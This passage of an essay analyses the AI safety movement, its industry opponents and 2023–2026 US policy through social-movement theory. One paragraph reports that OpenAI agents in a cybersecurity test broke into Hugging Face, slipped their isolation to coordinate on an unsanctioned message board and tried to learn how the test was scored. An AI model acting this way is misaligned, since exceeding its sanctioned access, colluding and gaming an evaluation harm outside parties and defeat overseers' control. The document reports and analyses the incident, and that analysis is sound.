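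Most of what Leading the Future spent that autumn went to safe seats. As White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), crypto groups had long given small sums to support candidates who were going to win anyway, which rewards allies and produces a high success rate. Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general elections, and all of them lost. In South Carolina, its Senate candidate, Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

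Groups that attacked the industry did much better. According to Gage, two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. Scott Wiener won the congressional seat that Pelosi was giving up. Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

AI safety's money does not explain all of these results, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the eleven were Republicans. Public First's record shows how much party mattered. The network spent money on candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won in November while its Republicans mostly lost. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) includes one of those Republicans, Rhett Marques of Alabama, who lost even though Public First spent $960,000 on his primary and his district had been redrawn in his party's favour.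 If support for AI safety had decided these races, it should have helped him too.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people gave other reasons, such as corruption and the cost of living. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races, but thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The ballot measures are clearer evidence of hostility to the industry, since voters weren't choosing between candidates from different parties. However, the measures concerned data centres, which people can oppose because of their electricity bills without being worried about extinction.

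### Countermovement or industry lobby

The sociologist Edward Walker studied consultants whom companies pay to get citizens to write to officials, attend hearings and otherwise take part in politics. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), he did not treat all such campaigns as fake, since many of the people consultants recruit sincerely hold the views they express. Consultants tend to look for people who are already active in politics, so their work gives more voice to those who already had plenty. Walker reserved the word "astroturf", meaning artificial grassroots, for campaigns that deceive, for example by hiding their sponsor or inventing supporters.

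Effective accelerationism is not astroturf. Its early members posted about thermodynamics without needing to be paid. The company founders who opposed SB 1047 are closer to Walker's cases, because investors with a financial stake in the outcome organised them, though most of the founders surely did dislike the bill.

Leading the Future is an industry lobby, even if Andreessen believes every word of his manifesto, because it has hardly any participants beyond a few donors who paid for advertisements. The Delaware companies are a separate problem, since they made it harder to see where the money went. The opposition therefore consists of a small countermovement and a rich lobby that share some arguments and at least one prominent person.

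The same test gives a similar result for AI safety. PauseAI's volunteers are a movement by any definition. Public First is as much a donors' project as Leading the Future, and most of the money Gage traces to it came from one AI company. Guardrails Alliance falls in between, with money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. The Future of Life Institute's payments to video creators resemble the campaigns Walker studied, and they count as deceptive if viewers don't learn who is paying.

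Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups the two super PAC networks together. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the election, and describes all of it as an effort to elect people who would advance the donors' preferred policies. Grouping the networks is fair as a complaint about how much influence a few rich people have, but it is less helpful for predicting policy, because those people spent millions trying to defeat each other's candidates.

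The AI safety movement differs from its opponents mainly in its volunteers. It can bring a thousand people to a march in London, while e/acc is better known for memes and a party in San Francisco. Money distinguishes the two sides much less clearly, and the safety side spent more in the 2026 elections.

### Innovation, open models and regulatory capture

The best argument for developing AI quickly is that, if advanced AI will cure diseases, people will die in each year of delay whom it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year, so the number of deaths it could have prevented may be enormous.

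About 60 million people die each year, which is roughly three-quarters of 1% of the 8 billion or so alive. A year's delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point, even if AI would have prevented every death in that year and future generations counted for nothing. Nobody knows whether a delay would do this, since it might give researchers time to make AI safe or let less careful developers catch up. The argument from innovation is strong only for someone who thinks a pause would do almost nothing for safety.

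None of this is a strong argument against SB 1047 or SB 53, whose requirements were plans and reports, not a pause. Opponents of laws like these more often complain that each state could set different rules, and that small companies can't afford the lawyers to deal with them all. That is a fair objection to state AI laws as a whole, but it applies less to these two. SB 1047 exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and the strictest duties in SB 53 fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A national law could still be better than either, but the ban that the House passed in 2025 would have suspended the state laws without replacing them with a national one.

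Open models raise a harder problem because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or alter it. Start-ups can build on the model without paying a large company, and independent researchers, including those who work on safety, can examine it. Critics feared that SB 1047 would make publishing weights too risky. Wiener changed the bill so that the shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model would be responsible for the result. Below that amount, the original developer could still be liable for failing to take reasonable care, and some companies might have kept their weights private as a precaution.

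Supporters of the bill replied that developers cannot take back a model once they publish it, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards. Both points are true, so the choice to publish depends on how dangerous the model is. The benefits of openness easily outweigh the risks for a weak model, but it is hard to see how benefits to start-ups could justify publishing one that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Both sides therefore need the model to be tested first, which is part of what SB 1047 would have required. However, California's rules would not bind a developer in China, so strict rules at home might mainly change whose open models people use.

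The third argument is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Andreessen made this argument in a June 2023 essay, using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was immoral, and bootleggers supported the same bans because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition.

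SB 1047 is a bad example of regulatory capture. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, when they should have welcomed it if it protected the largest companies. The accusation is more plausible for Anthropic's support of SB 53. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so the law mostly required its competitors to do what it already did. But capture requires a barrier that keeps smaller rivals out, and SB 53 barely affects them. A licensing system would be a much more serious barrier, and people who favour one ought to explain how a new company could get a licence.

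Regulatory capture can also take the form of a weak national law that overrides stronger state ones, which is roughly what Leading the Future wants. Spicer (2026), once Trump's press secretary, proposes in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Congress write Trump's accord with the AI companies into law. He sees this as a way for Republicans to win the issue by 2028. Making the accord's voluntary promises binding would have some value, but the companies had already agreed to all of them.

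## Washington from 2023 to 2026, as access opened, closed and reopened

Joe Biden signed federal AI safety rules in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked them on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Twenty months later he signed the accord that Spicer would write into law, in which six AI companies promised to let outside auditors check their safety controls. Throughout this period, the case for fearing advanced AI stayed much the same and AI safety's largest donor gave more each year, so neither the arguments nor the funding helps much to explain why federal policy changed direction twice.

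### Five kinds of opportunity and a window

Political opportunity theorists would look for the explanation in Washington. Their model is Doug McAdam's 1982 history of Black protest in the United States. In Meyer's summary, the civil rights movement became powerful only after outside changes made protest less dangerous and Black voters more valuable to politicians. The southern cotton economy collapsed, many Black families moved to northern cities, and lynchings declined. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools then encouraged what McAdam called "cognitive liberation", people's sense that their situation was unjust and they could change it.

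McAdam followed one movement over decades, so he looked for political conditions that change, whereas comparing countries requires conditions that are stable. Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) sorted four democracies by how open they were to new demands and how able they were to carry out policy. It classed the United States as open but weak, meaning that activists easily get a hearing but struggle to get anything lasting done.

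Tarrow's *Power in Movement* explains the rise and fall of movements by changes in opportunities and constraints. By the second edition, in 1998, it listed five opportunities: institutions that open to newcomers, unstable political alignments, divisions among elites, influential allies, and a state less ready to repress. Tarrow thought these worked by changing what people expect to achieve.

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a related idea, the policy window, in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while nobody in power is interested. A window opens when officials notice a problem, a workable proposal is available, and the politics favour action. It can close again within months. Some windows open predictably, such as at the start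 of a new presidency, and others follow a disaster.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the Accord

In the summer of 2023 neither party had a fixed position on AI. In July, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, later proposed licences for the most powerful models. Also in July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

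Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. The dangers it listed included models that could evade human control through deception. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so AI ethics researchers had reason to welcome it too. Kingdon's three elements were all present. ChatGPT had drawn officials' attention to the problem, researchers had proposals ready, and the White House wanted to act. But Congress had passed nothing, so the next president could revoke the order without its approval.

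The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Reuters had reported beforehand that the American delegation would not include staff from the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration's AI strategy followed in July and treated winning the AI race as an economic and national security necessity, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

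The U.S. government's strategy, *Winning the Race* (2025), was less hostile to AI safety than this suggests. It directed the renamed centre to test the most advanced models for national security risks, and it recommended research into how AI systems work and how to control them. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. So AI ethics lost more in 2025 than AI safety did, and some safety work survived because officials could describe it as security work.

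AI's growing ability to hack computers revived the subject in 2026. In June Trump signed an order that the White House titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which provides for classified tests of AI models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. The change suggests that the period was disputed and that those who wanted less delay prevailed.

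Advocates were still mostly outside. In September a coalition had to ask the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing rules of its own. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) is a public appeal of a kind that people with good access seldom need, although advocacy groups also send such letters out of habit. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that favours AI safeguards.)

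On 29 September Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor who also checks them, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the monitoring has to cover training as well as deployment. That matters to people who fear loss of control, because a dangerous system could cause harm before anyone sells it.

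The accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". On the same occasion, his vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the matter as settled.

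It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December, and set dates in January 2027 for minimum standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, the companies "committed" to the standards but only "will aim" to have their board committees meet. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies face no penalty for missing a date.

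| | Biden, to October 2023 | Trump, 2025 | Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness of institutions** | Open, with hearings and meetings in both branches | White House mostly closed, Congress still open | White House open to companies, much less to advocates |
| **Stability of alignments** | Unsettled, as neither party had a fixed position | Settled, with AI investors inside the governing coalition | Little change before the November elections |
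| **Divisions among elites** | Scientists divided, some executives asking for rules | Republicans divided over state AI laws | AI companies openly divided over safety |
| **Influential allies** | Senators in both parties, White House staff | Few in the executive branch | Amodei, whom Trump's supporters distrust |
| **Readiness to repress** | Low | Low | Low |
| **Missing from Kingdon's window** | Will in Congress | Political will | Will to make promises binding |
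| **Result** | Legal duty to report | Duty revoked, some testing kept | Voluntary access, audits and controls |

Repression can't explain anything here because it never varied. This fits Goodwin and Jasper's point that theorists developed the list mainly from movements of excluded groups, such as Black southerners, who could expect violence. People who already have full citizenship rights don't have to wait for repression to ease before they organize.

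Allies are harder to fit to the theory. Elon Musk had given AI safety its first large donation and had supported SB 1047, and he spent the first months of 2025 working for Trump in Washington. Few movements have had a nominal ally closer to a president, but it made no visible difference, perhaps because Musk by then owned an AI company that the reporting rules covered. Divisions among elites explain little more, since Republicans argued publicly about AI throughout the months when the White House was least interested in safety.

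Openness and alignments fit the closing of access well, because the presidency passed from people who had sought the movement's advice to people who had promised to discard it. These factors fit the reopening badly, because the president, his AI adviser and the majority in Congress were the same in September 2026 as a year earlier.

### The fellows in Congress

A sceptic about political opportunity would say, more simply, that donors bought the access in 2023. That October, just over two weeks before Biden signed his order, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022, ran the programme. Open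 Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

Critics told Bordelon that the network was steering Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain AI companies now. They also suspected regulatory capture, because licences could protect OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy and its donors.

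Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, although Horizon's founders had started the programme while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not exist to pursue particular policies, that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and that its fellows held a range of views.

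These replies address the charge that donors gave orders, but they deal less well with self-selection. An AI policy fellowship with this funding was always likely to attract people who already worried about AI, whether or not anyone asked about their views. Still, the offices that took the fellows could send them away or ignore them. Congress has long relied on such help. It closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since the 1970s. That December, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows through the association's programme. Congress's shortage of technical staff gave outsiders an opening, and rich people with various aims had noticed it.

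The fellows were most visible in Congress, which passed no major AI safety law. The evidence about money is stronger for the executive branch, which did act. In another investigation that December, Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had helped to draft Biden's order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The final text included several of RAND's ideas. The paid experts clearly had influence, but RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House before he took the job, so officials had reasons to call him that did not depend on a grant.

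### The same money under another president

The change of president in January 2025 provides a rough test of whether paid staff and organisations are enough to produce access, because the donors and organisations remained. Horizon kept placing fellows, RAND kept its researchers, and Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving that year, doubled its commitments to AI safety and related work. Yet the movement had much worse access in Washington in 2025 than in 2023.

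The earlier change supports the same conclusion. AI safety gained its best access yet in the year after it lost its second-largest source of money in FTX's collapse. Money and access rose together only in 2026. Part of the resource mobilization account could still hold if grants take time to produce results, since a donor pays for training first and the trainee meets a senator two years later. The doubling of funding in 2025 might then have increased access in 2026. But a delay can't explain why access fell in 2025, after several years of growing budgets.

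Resource mobilization theorists have a better reply: count the other side's money as well. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and other technology investors gave to Trump's campaign in 2024. Higher spending partly explains who gained access, which shows that people sometimes create a movement's opportunities by spending money. But Andreessen was already very rich when he published his manifesto in October 2023, and his wealth did not stop Biden from signing the order two weeks later. His money began to bring results in the White House after someone who agreed with him had won an election, and technology donors were a small part of why Trump won.

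So the comparison between 2023 and 2025 suggests that political opportunity explains policy access better than resource mobilization does. It doesn't cover recruitment. It also rests on one change of government, so some other difference between the two years may have mattered.

The movement's goals also affected its results. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared the effects of movements against nuclear energy in 18 rich countries before the Chernobyl accident. Public opinion, conflict among elites and political institutions all mattered, but which of them mattered depended on the movement's goal. In Washington, some of AI safety's goals asked much more of officials than others. Officials gave some support to testing models for dangerous abilities in every period, even 2025, but none to a pause. A theory that treats access for AI safety as a single thing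 that officials grant or refuse will miss this difference.

William Gamson distinguished between recognition and new advantages, a distinction Meyer and Minkoff mention among the ways to measure policy success. A movement gains recognition when officials accept its people as legitimate representatives, and new advantages when it gets some of what it asked for. In 2023 AI safety got both. In 2026 it got several measures its researchers had long recommended, including outside audits, which had been part of SB 1047, but the people in the discussions ran companies. Gamson called new advantages without recognition preemption. Amodei's presence makes this classification less certain, since many people in AI safety regard him as one of their own and many others regard him as the problem.

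Meyer's research on nuclear weapons would suggest that people without access will turn to the public, and some did. *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, both reported the accord and announced Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But the organizers must have planned the campaign well before the signing, so it can't have been a reaction to the accord itself.

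### Naming the opportunity afterwards

Anyone who classifies these three periods as open or closed in December 2026 already knows how each one ended. This hindsight is central to Goodwin and Jasper's objection. They wrote in 1999 that researchers were applying the word opportunity to "virtually anything that, in retrospect, can be seen as having helped" a movement. Biden's interest in AI was an opportunity. If the accord turns out to matter, Trump's dislike of regulation may be counted as one too, because it led him to accept a voluntary deal quickly instead of waiting years for Congress.

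Tarrow himself had given a similar warning in 1996 about explanations that specify the opportunity after the event. In his reply to Goodwin and Jasper, *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics*, he accuses them of caricature and of behaving like "paradigm warriors" trying to defeat a rival group of researchers when they could have combined its theory with others. He is partly right, as Goodwin and Jasper do choose some easy targets, but he doesn't answer their objection, because a theory that can be combined with others can still fit every outcome.

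Goodwin and Jasper also object to Kingdon's window metaphor. They argue that institutions seldom shut people out altogether and more often steer them down one route and away from another. The events of 2025 support their argument. With the White House closed to them, AI safety groups put their effort into state legislatures, Congress and eventually elections. Kingdon's metaphor can describe the closing, but it doesn't predict where the groups would turn next.

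One way to limit hindsight is to use only features of government that nobody can reinterpret later, as Kitschelt did. But the American constitution was the same in all three periods, so his variables can't explain why policy changed between them. They do help to explain why it changed so easily, since a system with weak capacity produced an order but no law. The variables that did change are the ones a researcher can most easily adjust to fit. Meyer and Minkoff also distinguish a political system's general openness from its openness to a particular cause. Trump's White House in 2025 was wide open to the AI industry, so anyone who calls it closed has to specify to whom, and in practice people often work that out by seeing who got in.

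Meyer and Minkoff want a theory that lets researchers see opportunities "prospectively". In the summer of 2024, a theorist could have read the Republican platform and predicted that the order would survive a Democratic victory but not a Republican one. The second half of that prediction came true. Any reader of the platform could have made the same forecast without a theory, so the success isn't impressive, but the forecast was possible in advance and could have been wrong.

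In January 2026 the same theorist, looking at the same president, advisers and Congress, should have predicted another year with little federal interest in AI safety, and would have been wrong. The new factor was the incidents that preceded the accord. Mascellino links the accord's language about models that hack or enter systems unexpectedly to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, three of the six signatories. Calling the incidents an opportunity would stretch the word to include the grievance itself, as happened in the study of Reagan's Central America policy. Kingdon's account fits 2026 better because it allows for disasters that open policy windows, though he doesn't claim to know when a disaster will come.

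The Democrats' victory in the House elections allows a fairer test of whether political alignments or incidents matter more. From January 2027 Democrats will run the House committees, while control of the White House stays the same. If alignments matter most, AI safety researchers and advocates should appear at more House hearings than in 2025 and 2026, and the House should pass some binding version of the accord, even in a year without serious incidents. If incidents matter most, interest should fade in both the House and the White House during such a year and return in both after the next serious incident. A researcher could decide now which hearings and bills to count, before any of them happen.

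### Ideas and money while the setting changes

Neither ideas nor money can explain why access changed, because both were present in 2023 and 2025 but had much less effect in 2025. Each side in the ideas-versus-money dispute still tends to find support for its explanation in 2023. The 2023 executive order repeated arguments that AI safety researchers had been making for years, and people backed by donors' money had helped to write it.

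Ideas and money still mattered, since something that stays constant can be necessary. When Biden's staff wanted a policy in 2023, researchers could offer them a computing threshold and a set of tests. When Trump's staff wanted one in 2026, audits and alignment monitoring were familiar ideas with specialists who could carry them out. Donors had paid for much of that preparation, as they had in Britain. On this reading, persuasion and grants determine which policies are available, while elections and events determine when officials take them up. A weakness of this reading is that incidents also persuade people. Some officials in 2026 may have changed their minds because a warning they had once dismissed had started to come true, in which case ideas mattered more than the timing suggests.

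The companies' choice of auditors by 31 December will show who gained from the reopening. If they hire specialist testers such as METR, formerly ARC Evals, people whom the AI safety movement trained will help carry out the audits. They may instead choose large accounting firms, in which case the movement will have supplied the idea but had little say in how it is applied.

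## The alarms of 2023 and 2026 and the surge in support

The incidents that revived official interest in AI safety in 2026 also brought thousands of strangers to PauseAI. Sociologists have two main ideas to explain surges like this. A suddenly imposed grievance is a harm or threat that arrives abruptly, such as an accident, and mobilizes people who were inactive. A moral shock is an event or piece of news that offends or alarms people so much that they become willing to act, even if they don't know any activists. An accident can be both, but a photograph or a sentence can also cause a moral shock when nothing new has happened.

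### Three Mile Island and the animal rights protesters

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the protests that followed and published his findings in 1981. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) reports his finding that anti-nuclear activity around the nearby city of Harrisburg rose sharply after the accident. This was awkward for resource mobilization theorists, who assumed that grievances are always plentiful, because here protest had followed a sudden new grievance.

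Walsh gave weight to how organised the area had been before the accident, as well as to the accident itself. He thought that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available", a phrase quoted in *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985). Opponents of nuclear power had spent years explaining what was wrong with reactors, so frightened residents did not have to work it out for themselves.

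In a later study, Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) used surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four local groups that formed in one small part of Pennsylvania in response to the accident. They found two separate paths into protest. In two of the communities, people were less likely to be recruited through established social networks.

Existing organisations far from the accident also gained from it. Californians had already founded the Abalone Alliance in 1977 to fight the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and police arrested 47 people at its first blockade. In June 1979, three months after Three Mile Island, more than 40,000 people attended a rally against the plant, according to PBS SoCal's *Across the Blue Line*.

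In *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), James Jasper and Jane Poulsen gave more weight to the shock. They surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters about their reasons for taking part. Fewer of the animal rights protesters than the anti-nuclear protesters cited family, friends or earlier activism. They had often joined in direct response to pictures and words, whereas anti-nuclear protest relied more on recruiting through existing networks. Jasper and Poulsen argued that the most effective shocks use "condensing symbols", which pack a whole argument into something a stranger can grasp at once.

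Their evidence is limited because people may remember a horrifying photograph better than the friend who showed it to them, and a survey of protesters leaves out people who were upset by the same photograph but stayed home. Shocks may also be better at bringing people into a cause than at keeping them there. The sociologist Corey Lee Wrenn notes in *A Month of Vegan Research* that most people become vegan because they know other vegans.

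### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation. No leading company paused. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May.

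For people worried about extinction, this was a moral shock without a suddenly imposed grievance, because nobody had suffered an accident. The alarm came from what the new systems could do and from the fears of eminent people. Illustrators and translators who were losing work had an ordinary grievance.

Scientists and officials responded to the alarm of 2023, but almost nobody protested. PauseAI started that May, and its British branch held its first protest later in the year, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller, who now runs the branch, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came. Yet in the United States, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were already concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

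Walsh's work suggests a reason for the difference. In 2023, researchers and officials could turn to people who had been developing the argument for two decades, and to institutes that would employ them. A frightened member of the public could sign the letter but had hardly any organisation to join. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, adds that the public in 2023 was mostly astonished by AI and not yet angry about it, so Hinton had no existing backlash to draw on when he gave his warning.

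### The break-in at Hugging Face and the figure of 10%

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

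Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X in the second week of September. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, replied that Coxon was right and gave a probability, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed both statements. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

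Journalists soon merged the two statements. The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and shortens the period, and Foot also attached the 10% to the end of the decade. The shorter period more than doubles the implied annual risk. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years means about 1% a year, while 10% over the four years to the end of 2030 means about 2.6% a year. One would expect this kind of mistake if "10%" was working as a condensing symbol, since the number was easy to repeat without its source or the period it covered.

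Most of these arguments had been made before. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when asked about loss of control. Several people had also resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million in two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

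Lichtenberg attributes the gap mainly to the backlash against data centres. Most Americans did not oppose them until February or March 2026. By September, 64% thought it a bad idea to build them quickly, and many worried about their electricity bills. This helps explain why Coxon did better than Hinton or Leike, but it explains less well why he did a hundred times better than Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning against data centres.

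The break-in and the response from inside Anthropic were probably the more important changes since Sharma's resignation. People who had read that AI agents attacked a real company had less reason to dismiss Coxon's fears as science fiction. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the resignation itself unsurprising and Hubinger's confirmation much more shocking. It was also hard to accuse Coxon of advertising his employer's product, since he had left two months before any of his shares vested, as he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

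Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

The order of events suggests that the accident was not enough to cause the surge. If people had been reacting to the break-in alone, PauseAI's surge should have come in July, or in August, when METR described what the agents had done. Miller dated the change to the week of Coxon's post, when "suddenly the message clicks". The break-in gave people a reason to believe the warning, which also explained what the break-in meant.

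### From two protesters to a thousand

| Date | PauseAI in London | Reported number | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First protest, outside Google DeepMind | 2 | None, though any growth from two looks spectacular |
| February 2026 | March past AI company offices in King's Cross | About 300 | PauseAI shared it with Pull The Plug, which estimated 500 |
| September 2026 | New sign-ups after the warnings | Tens of thousands | Signing up takes far less effort than marching |
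| 21 November 2026 | March for a moratorium | About 1,000 | Anadolu Agency reported hundreds |

None of these is an independent count, and the September figure comes from Foot's report in a local newspaper. PauseAI also demonstrated at Downing Street on 15 September, according to Foot, or on the 16th, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Mills reports that PauseAI described the November march as its largest rally.

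PauseAI had been growing before anyone had heard of Coxon. Miller described three years of fairly steady growth on an exponential curve, and its organisers had estimated earlier in 2026 that London turnout was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would have become about 700 by 21 November. But roughly half of the February marchers had come with Pull The Plug, and starting from PauseAI's 150 gives only about 350. So if 1,000 people marched in November, the alarms may have added somewhere between 300 and 650 of them. If the true number was in the middle hundreds, they may have added nobody. (The seven-month estimate is itself shaky, because it relies on a handful of protests, some of which the organisers had worked much harder on than others.)

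The sign-ups are much better evidence of a surge, since PauseAI's earlier growth would not have produced tens of thousands of them in a few days. But "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so no more than about 5% of the new supporters marched in November, even if every marcher had joined in September. Many may have lived too far away. Still, the proportion is close to that in the Dutch peace study, where about 6% of the people who might have gone to the demonstration went.

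This makes it hard to say whether PauseAI's growth fits Jasper and Poulsen's account of animal rights. Miller said that huge numbers of people were joining for the first time, and someone who fills in a web form after reading a viral post looks like a stranger recruited by a shock. But the thousand people who marched may already have had friends in the group. PauseAI could find out by asking its marchers when they joined and how much family, friends and earlier activism influenced them. If shocks can get strangers onto the street, those who joined after Coxon's post should rate all three influences lower than those who joined before it.

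### What the polls measured

Opinion polls are an even worse guide to how many people the alarms moved. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, about a week after Coxon's post. By the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival.

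These numbers come from different survey questions, so the apparent steep rise may not be real. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most buyers of fire insurance are, so the 73% could have been just as high a year earlier. Quinnipiac also found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

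YouGov's comparison with 2023 is more useful, and it shows that concern did not rise across the board. By September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had grown from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had slipped from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same AI progress, so a reaction to that progress alone would presumably have raised concern in both. But their politics differed, and a Republican president friendly to the AI industry had taken office in between. Conservatives may have been slower to see a danger in something their own side was promoting.

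The figures were already high before the shock. In October 2025, more than half of Americans apparently expected AI to destroy humanity, yet PauseAI's largest London protest had drawn well under a hundred people. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Coxon's post can't have persuaded most of the public that AI would destroy humanity, since they already believed it, and seems more likely to have made that belief feel urgent for a small minority.

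### Why AlphaGo alarmed so few people

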